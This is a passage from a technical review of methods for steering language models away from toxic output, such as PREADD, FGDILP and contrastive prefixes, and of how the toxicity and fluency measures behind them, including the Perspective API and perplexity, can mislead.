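| OPT-6.7B alone | 0.152 | 49.9 | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.441 | 66.3 |
| PREADD, fixed sentence | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| PREADD, similar toxic sentence | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 | 75.5 |

The instruction made the output more toxic, as a similar text prefix had done in the 2022 test. A model without instruction training may respond to the mention of profanity and ignore the "not". PREADD uses this tendency by adding a prefix that describes toxic text, which such a model can imitate, and subtracting the prefix's effect.

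The reductions are modest. On toxic prompts, the fixed sentence lowered average toxicity by 20% and raised perplexity by 10%. On GPT-J, another model with about 6 billion parameters, it lowered toxicity from 0.301 to 0.269 and barely changed perplexity. The similar toxic sentence lowered toxicity to 0.240 but raised perplexity from 56.9 to 74.4. The better version therefore depends on the model, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the wording matters too.

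Human raters judged 400 continuations of toxic prompts from each method. They called 56% of OPT's continuations toxic, compared with 44% for PREADD with the fixed sentence. They called 62% of OPT's continuations fluent and 57% of PREADD's, a difference small enough to be chance. In an earlier trial with 100 direct comparisons, raters preferred the unsteered model for fluency, 41% to 32%. Pei and colleagues thought this format was flawed because it penalized continuations that were only slightly less fluent. The result still suggests that readers can notice a small loss of fluency when they see the texts together.

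Stronger settings reduced toxicity further but sharply increased perplexity. At a strength of 3, average toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.236 and perplexity was 96.6. At 5, they were 0.213 and 198.4. DetoxiGen's perplexity rose much more slowly with strength, as expected from a formula that limits how much it can favor unusual words. The difference in sampling also affects this comparison, since Pei and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary. They note that top-*p* sampling could remove the nonsensical words that strong settings promote.

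PREADD suits someone who wants control without training data, but it also needs two passes per token and access to the model's output probabilities. Some commercial services return only some of these probabilities. Liu and colleagues could see only the 100 most probable tokens from GPT-3 Ada, OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model at the time, but DExperts still lowered its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. PREADD's text prefix could also work through such a service, but a soft prompt could not, because the service accepts words and not vectors.

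### Text prefixes chosen for each input

One fixed sentence may not match the kind of abuse that a given prompt tends to produce. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, therefore have the model supply its own toxic and non-toxic examples for every prompt. Their method, FGDILP, works as follows:

1. The model writes several continuations of the prompt.
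2. The program asks the same model whether each continuation contains, for example, a threat, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It repeats this for six kinds of toxicity.
3. The continuation with the highest "Yes" probability for each kind becomes a negative text prefix, and the least toxic continuation becomes the positive one.
4. The program places each of these seven texts in front of the prompt and runs the frozen model on all of them.
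5. In every layer, it subtracts the attention output for the positive version from that for each negative version, combines the six differences, and subtracts the result from the attention output for the ordinary prompt.

The contrast thus changes the model's internal state before the model computes any word probabilities. To combine the six differences, the program first discards the smallest values. At each remaining position in the vectors, it totals the positive and negative values separately, picks the sign with the larger total, and keeps the largest value with that sign. For example, if three differences have the values 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 at some position, the positive total of 0.8 is larger than the negative total of 0.2, so the combined value is 0.5.

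Yi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 large with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with a classifier trained by other researchers. They report 7,785 toxic and 2,122 non-toxic prompts, but the two counts are probably swapped, because only about 22% of the dataset's prompts are toxic. Toxification Reversal also changes attention outputs, but it uses a single negative text prefix.

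| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large alone | 85.8% | 12.98 | 38.9% | 12.01 |
| Toxification Reversal | 62.6% | 15.18 | 17.5% | 14.10 |
| FGDILP | 51.9% | 22.91 | 15.4% | 21.98 |
| DExperts | 45.6% | 14.84 | 10.4% | 13.50 |
| GeDi | 34.2% | 49.20 | 24.7% | 38.77 |

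FGDILP reduced toxicity more than Toxification Reversal, but on non-toxic prompts the improvement was only two percentage points, while perplexity rose from 14.10 to 21.98. Its text was also less diverse, with a distinct-2 of 0.72 instead of 0.82. Three human evaluators still found FGDILP's text more fluent than Toxification Reversal's, but they compared the two on only 50 prompts. DExperts did better on both toxicity and perplexity, but it needs two additional trained models.

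The evidence that each kind of toxicity needs its own prefix is weak. In a smaller test, the full method had a toxicity probability of 52.2%. Taking the six most toxic continuations, regardless of kind, gave 52.5%, and using six random negative prefixes gave 58.0%. Choosing clearly toxic examples seems to matter more than covering every category.

The method needs no training, but it takes a lot of compute to run. For each token, the model processes eight versions of the text, one without a prefix and seven with one. It also has to write and classify the candidate prefixes beforehand.

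Yi and colleagues also tested chat models on 526 prompts built from jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. For Llama-2-7B-chat, FGDILP cut the toxicity probability of the answers from 32.1% to 10.0%. But the share classified as toxic by Llama Guard, a second classifier that takes in each answer together with its question, rose slightly from 27.6% to 28.8%. By that measure, the steering made the wording milder without making the answers more acceptable in context. Perplexity also almost tripled, from 4.10 to 12.05. On Vicuna-7B, another chat model, toxicity probability fell from 51.1% to 4.1%, and the share Llama Guard classified as toxic fell from 50.2% to 33.5%.

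### Subtracting a general prefix

*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* uses subtraction to deal with unwanted imitation. It trains one prefix on texts with the desired attribute, such as positive film reviews, and a general prefix on the whole dataset. Both use only the language-model loss. During generation, the program combines the logits that the frozen model produces with each prefix, which amounts to

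$$P\propto\frac{P_{\text{specific}}^{\,a}}{P_{\text{general}}^{\,a-1}}$$

Suppose $a$ is 3, as in the paper's sentiment experiment. If "film" has a probability of 0.10 with either prefix, its new weight is 0.10³/0.10², which is still 0.10. If "excellent" has a probability of 0.04 with the positive prefix and 0.02 with the general one, its new weight is 0.04³/0.02², or 0.16. The subtraction favors words that distinguish positive reviews from reviews in general. But "film" becomes less likely only relative to such words and doesn't return to the probability it would have without a prefix, so some of the reviewers' style should remain.

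The researchers tested this method by itself on sentiment and topic, but not on toxicity. Compared with plain prefix-tuning, it raised the share of text with the intended sentiment from 71.9% to 80.3% and lowered perplexity from 21.82 to 20.48. The share of text on the intended topic rose from 84.8% to 86.5%, and perplexity fell from 36.42 to 34.05. Training the specific prefixes contrastively as well brought the sentiment figure to 89.0%, with a perplexity of 22.67, so contrast during training and contrast during generation can evidently complement each other.

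The paper tested non-toxicity only in an experiment that controlled topic, sentiment and toxicity together. The specific prefix was trained on 10,000 non-toxic comments and the general one on 20,000 randomly chosen comments. The resulting text scored 93.7% for non-toxicity, compared with 92.3% and 92.7% for two versions of contrastive prefixes. The prompts were openings such as "The potato" and "The lake", which rarely lead to abuse. The paper gives neither perplexity nor a figure for the unsteered model in this experiment. It is therefore unknown how much a general prefix would help with detoxification, even though it was designed to stop the output from imitating the training comments.

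## How well the evidence holds under other measures, for other speakers and on newer models

Most of the toxicity figures for prefixes come from the Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained this classifier without a changelog and gave users no way to request an older version. The same sentence can therefore receive different scores in different years.

### How far the toxicity scores moved

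Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the change by sending all of RealToxicityPrompts through the API again in February 2023. The text was identical, but the scores were much lower:

| | Published scores, 2020 | New scores, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
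| Average toxicity of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity of the human continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The reported fall in toxic prompts is 49%, although these counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

The change affects which prompts a study uses as well as how it scores the output. Qian and colleagues' filter left them with 203 prompts. With the 2023 scores, it would probably keep more, including some that the older classifier had labelled abusive.

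Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the continuations that Gehman and colleagues collected from five models. When they updated only the continuation scores, every model looked less toxic. When they updated the prompt scores too, measured toxicity rose again, especially for toxic prompts, probably because the prompts still labeled toxic in 2023 were the more extreme ones. Researchers often keep the 2020 prompt labels and score only their new continuations, which makes their models look safer than a consistent test would.

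Comparisons within one study are less vulnerable if the researchers score every method at about the same time. The drop from 57.4% to 21.7% in the 2022 test is also much larger than the changes in average scores that Pozzobon and colleagues found. The problem is worse when a study copies older results, as Niu and colleagues did in testing DetoxiGen.

Toxicity scores for the same text can change within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, the benchmark from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, about six months after its release. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top.

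HELM also uses the API differently. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM takes the score of the first passage the API marks within a text, while the original protocol takes the score of the whole text. Results from the two protocols are therefore not comparable, even if both use the same version of the classifier.

### What the end of the service takes away

Jigsaw will keep the API running until December 31, 2026, but it stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and won't help users migrate. Once the API closes, nobody will be able to rescore the 2022 continuations or score a new method's output on the same scale.

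Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the API, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. They argue that the closure makes existing results impossible to verify and leaves known biases unexplained, because outsiders have never had access to the model or full details of its annotators. To preserve some of the evidence, they released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to get Perspective scores for new model output.

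For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, alongside calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and a fixed version. They also recommend that anyone who uses a language model as a judge publish its settings and instructions. They list ten requirements for a permanent replacement, including a citable version number, a clear definition of what the tool measures, sensitivity to context, independence from the systems it evaluates, and funding from several institutions. They did not build or test such a tool, and they say that no available classifier has both adequate versioning and a clearly bounded definition.

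Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Jigsaw's Perspective, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public challenges, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. This weakens the check that Saglam and Kalogerias ran on TIDE, because Detoxify and Perspective may agree only because they make the same mistakes.

The evaluation of contrastive prefixes has a related problem. Qian and colleagues trained the prefixes on labels from a Jigsaw challenge and evaluated them with a Jigsaw classifier. If annotators wrongly marked some harmless expressions as toxic, the non-toxic prefix could learn to avoid those expressions and score better for it. Hartmann and colleagues call this kind of evaluation circular. Human judges or a classifier trained on independently collected labels could reveal such an error.

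### What perplexity depends on

Earlier comparisons showed that perplexity depends on the scoring model. It also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, so a low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. Suppose that the scoring model and the generating model both give three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives an average perplexity of about 2.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the same generating model picks the first token nearly every time, and perplexity falls to 1.5. The perplexities in the TIDE experiment were low because it sampled at a low temperature.

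Length also affects perplexity, because later words are usually easier to predict. If the first five tokens have an average negative log-probability of 4 and all later ones have 3, a 20-token continuation has a perplexity of 25.8 and a 50-token one has 22.2. A study can therefore report better fluency just because its continuations were longer.

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, compare perplexity with SLOR, a measure that allows for how common the words are in general. For a text $S$ of $|S|$ tokens,

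$$\text{SLOR}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\bigl(\log p_M(S)-\log p_u(S)\bigr)$$

where $p_M(S)$ is the probability of the text according to the scoring model and $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities without any context. Higher is better. Suppose one text uses common words, with a probability of 0.1 each in context and 0.01 without it. Its perplexity is 10 and its SLOR is log 10, or 2.3. Another text uses rarer words, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. Its perplexity is 100, which looks much worse, but its SLOR is log 100, or 4.6, because the context makes those words a hundred times more likely.

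SLOR still penalizes avoiding abuse when the prompt leads to it. If a polite word is as common overall as the insult it replaces but ten times less likely in that context, SLOR penalizes the choice as much as log-perplexity does.

In the sentiment experiment, perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems very differently. When Lorandi and Belz left out the large chat models, the two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of −0.98 (−1 would be perfect agreement because the scales run in opposite directions). Falcon 40B, a chat model given only an instruction, had a perplexity of 1,911 but a SLOR close to the best. Lorandi and Belz suggest that the scoring models may treat good but unusual text as unlikely. A few extreme texts could also have raised the average perplexity. For example, if nine texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 20,000, the average is 2,018.

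Neither perplexity nor SLOR detects a lack of variety. CTRL, a model with built-in style controls, had the best scores on both in the topic experiment, but its distinct-2 was only 4.2%, compared with 61.9% for GeDi. A fluency score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of diversity.

### Published systems under the same test conditions

Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts, with three random seeds and the settings from the original papers. They tested control of sentiment, topic and required keywords, and measured the first two by averaging the results of three classifiers. They did not test toxicity, so their study provides no direct evidence about detoxification, but it does show how reliable published claims about this kind of steering are.

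They could match eight of their results with published ones on the same prompts. Five were lower than the original, three were higher, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.31. Some examples, as the percentage of texts with the intended attribute, are:

| System and attribute | Published result | Lorandi and Belz |
|---|---|---|
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.31% | 92.18% |
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.59% |
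| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.68% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.22% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.53% |

DisCup's trained soft prompt held up well in this comparison, which used GPT-2 large and neutral prompts. Shi and colleagues reported much weaker results for DisCup, but those came from a smaller model and prompts with the opposite sentiment. Prior CTG, which combines prefix-tuning with a trained mapping between vector spaces, lost about eight percentage points on each attribute but remained effective. Both results come from the original researchers' released models, so they don't show whether newly trained prompts or prefixes would work equally well.

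The result for DExperts needs more caution, because with two possible sentiments, a system whose steering had no effect would score 50%. DExperts also took only 0.19 seconds per text, compared with 0.50 for DisCup, even though it has to run additional guide models. Those models may not have been working properly, though different text lengths or batching might also explain the speed. Another system, Multi CTG, also performed almost exactly at chance, controlling sentiment in 50.1% of cases and one of four topics in 24.9%. Both results look more like failed runs than fair estimates of what the methods can do.

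GeDi had no published result on the same prompts. In the new test it achieved the intended topic in 84.0% of texts and the intended sentiment in 91.2%. The sentiment figure is the average of its scores under three classifiers, which were 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. With only one classifier, as in most toxicity studies, its score could have differed by more than 16 points depending on which was used.

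### Harmless text that becomes less likely

An average toxicity score doesn't show which harmless expressions a model has also learned to avoid. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this by measuring detoxified models' perplexity on existing, non-toxic text. A high value means that the detoxified model has become worse at predicting that kind of language. Most detoxification studies instead use a separate model to measure the perplexity of newly generated text.

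With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic text in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on text that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The gap between dialects also grew as the researchers strengthened the detoxification. At GeDi's strongest settings, perplexity on text with features of African-American English was more than 400 times that on White-aligned English. Such a model would be of little use for continuing text in African-American English.

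Classifiers make a similar error. Hartmann and colleagues cite Jigsaw's early finding that its model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. Outsiders can't examine the annotation process, so they can't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments caused these errors.

Contrastive training could pass such a bias on to a prefix. Suppose "gay" occurs in one in 500 comments labeled toxic but only one in 5,000 labeled non-toxic, because people often use it as an insult. The discriminative loss would then favor a non-toxic prefix that makes the word less likely. Unless the prefix learned to distinguish hostile from harmless contexts, it would also suppress the word in ordinary sentences. Toxicity scores would not show the problem, since text that never mentions gay people can still score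 low on toxicity.

This remains a hypothesis for contrastive prefixes, because Xu and colleagues published their study a year before Qian and colleagues introduced the method. A researcher could easily test it by computing the frozen model's perplexity on harmless text from different groups, with and without the non-toxic prefix, and comparing the increases. The test needs neither new text nor the Perspective API.

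Biases also differ between languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective scores German text as more toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which a Hindi insult scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A prefix trained or evaluated in another language could therefore look better or worse only because of the scorer's bias.

A detoxified model may also treat groups unequally without using abusive language. For example, it might mention careers more often when it writes about men than about women. This pattern would be biased even if no single text were toxic. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) found that DExperts reduced toxicity more than the other models in one comparison but amplified social bias. The paper therefore proposes reducing both at once by adjusting a small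 number of the model's parameters during generation.

Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, question whether reducing automatic toxicity scores further is worthwhile. Existing methods had already brought those scores very low, and the researchers found it unclear whether lower ones would make text less toxic to human readers. Further optimization might only worsen side effects. The researchers also found that the language models picked up the classifier's biases, and they recommend checking how detoxification affects different topics and dialects. Their study, too, predates contrastive prefixes, and Qian and colleagues did not include human ratings in their detoxification experiment.

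### Replies that endorse abuse

A reply can be offensive without containing an offensive word. In one of Qian and Yan's examples, a user writes, "i'll kill them again", and DialoGPT with a contrastive prefix answers, "Alright, See you at the party!" A classifier given only the reply has no basis for flagging it.

Qian and Yan therefore want to control the reply's stance as well as its wording. A reply may agree or disagree with an inoffensive remark, but it should not support an offensive one. The program has to take the user's remark into account, so one fixed prefix isn't enough.

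Their method starts with toxic and non-toxic contrastive prefixes, then adds two "meta prefixes", one for acceptable stances and one for unacceptable stances. It works in three steps:

1. The program places a meta prefix before the user's remark, and the frozen model turns the two into a new stance prefix that fits the remark.
2. The program adds the numbers in this stance prefix to those in the toxicity prefix.
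3. The frozen model writes its reply with the combined prefix in place.

During training, the language-model loss teaches the prefixes to reproduce replies of the right kind. The stance loss applies only to offensive remarks:

$$L_s=\max(m-d_s,0)^2$$

The stance loss has the same form as the unsupervised contrastive loss, but $d_s$ is the distance between the stance prefixes that the two meta prefixes produce for the same remark, and the margin $m$ is 0.8. This loss makes the two stance prefixes different, but the language-model loss has to determine which one supports the remark.

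A third loss, the context loss, has the same form. It pushes apart the average stance prefixes that the "acceptable" meta prefix produces for offensive and inoffensive remarks, so that the model learns to treat the two kinds of remark differently.

Qian and Yan trained and tested the method on ToxiChat, a collection of Reddit discussions and model replies with human labels for offensiveness and stance. An automatic classifier estimated how strongly each new reply supported the user's remark. "Stance shift" is the total change in the average scores for supporting, denying, commenting and asking in replies to inoffensive remarks, so a lower value means less interference with ordinary conversation.

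| Method | Support for offensive remarks | Stance shift on inoffensive remarks | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT alone | 0.253 | – | 0.156 | 110.43 |
| Plain prefix | 0.323 | 0.255 | 0.158 | 161.73 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.324 | 0.252 | 0.157 | 183.91 |
| Stance control | 0.225 | 0.089 | 0.157 | 156.85 |
| Stance control without the stance loss | 0.219 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 156.33 |
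| Stance control without the context loss | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 454.61 |
| Stance control without either loss | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 430.91 |

The full method reduced support for offensive remarks by 11% compared with DialoGPT alone, but raised perplexity by 42%. The ordinary contrastive prefix increased support by 28%, possibly because Qian and Yan removed neutral replies from the training data, which left mainly replies that agreed or disagreed. With this prefix, denials of offensive remarks also became more common and neutral comments became rarer.

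The stance loss reduced the change in stance on inoffensive remarks, but support for offensive remarks was slightly higher with it. The context loss seems more important, because perplexity almost tripled without it. Qian and Yan call both losses critical, but the evidence for the stance loss is weaker.

The average toxicity scores also combine two opposite results. The contrastive prefix lowered the toxicity of replies to inoffensive remarks from 0.139 to 0.123, but toxicity rose from 0.188 to 0.215 when the user's remark was offensive. The prefix did worse with offensive remarks, where people would most want it to help, although the test set had only 300 examples and Qian and Yan used one random seed.

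Better stance control also doesn't guarantee a good answer. The full method's reply to the user who threatened to kill again offered to teach them "how to deal with a situation like this". The stance scores come from an automatic classifier, and Qian and Yan report no human ratings of the replies' safety.

### Trained prefixes on larger and newer models

Qian and colleagues tested contrastive prefixes as a way to reduce toxicity on GPT-2 medium, and Qian and Yan tested them on DialoGPT medium. Both models have 345 million parameters, so neither experiment shows whether the method would work on a model with billions.

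Experiments on larger models provide only indirect evidence. DetoxiGen reduced toxicity in Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it did so by subtracting the effect of toxic soft prompts during generation. Trained safety prompts made 7-billion-parameter chat models refuse harmful requests more often, which is a different task from detoxifying text. Ordinary prefix-tuning performed far worse than LoRA at classifying text on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. These results show that trained prompts can influence larger models, but not how much toxicity a contrastive prefix would remove or how it would affect fluency.

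A 2022 paper by Wang and others on the limits of domain-adaptive training, which means training a model further on non-toxic text, may also provide evidence. Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of detoxification that adjusts only a small number of parameters, as training an adapter or a prefix does. But a prefix trained this way would correspond to plain prefix-tuning, because it would learn only to imitate non-toxic text. Even comparing it directly with an adapter would not show the effect of contrastive training.

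More recent detoxification research has often used other steering methods. Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, trained a small model on safe text and mixed its final internal state with that of a larger one, at a ratio of 1 to 9. They tested this method on four versions of Llama-2-7B with the 1,199 challenging prompts. They compared it only with the original models and a simplified version of the method, not with trained prefixes.

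The results were also weak. Toxicity fell from 41.87 to 38.59 on a model adapted for finance, but only from 41.59 to 41.07 on a chat model and from 46.18 to 46.17 on a medical model. In both of the published examples, which the researchers present as improvements, the method replaced an abusive continuation with the same phrase, "up the upcoming re-election". The phrase works after "he's screwing", the end of the first prompt, but makes no sense after "Hey, man", the end of the second. Average perplexity can fail to reflect such a mismatch.

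In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer individual attention heads. They look for heads whose output is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that changing the output should remove the toxicity and restoring it should bring the toxicity back. They can't observe both outcomes for the same text, so they estimate a score from existing examples and try to account for shared factors such as topic and style.

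The program selects the highest-scoring heads and adds to their outputs a vector that points from toxic toward non-toxic text. A global version uses the same vector for every input, while a local version calculates it from examples similar to the current text, since a veiled insult may need a different correction from a threat. The largest advantage Wang and colleagues report over the methods they compared it with is a 5.34% greater reduction in toxicity. They do not mention trained prefixes in their discussion of earlier detoxification research.

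Within a single layer, CausalDetox and a one-position prefix both add a vector to the output of attention heads. The prefix does this to every head and also reduces the weight of the existing text. CausalDetox changes only selected heads and leaves those weights alone in the layer where it intervenes. This might do less harm to fluency, but confirming it would require testing both methods on the same frozen model, with the same prompts and human readers.
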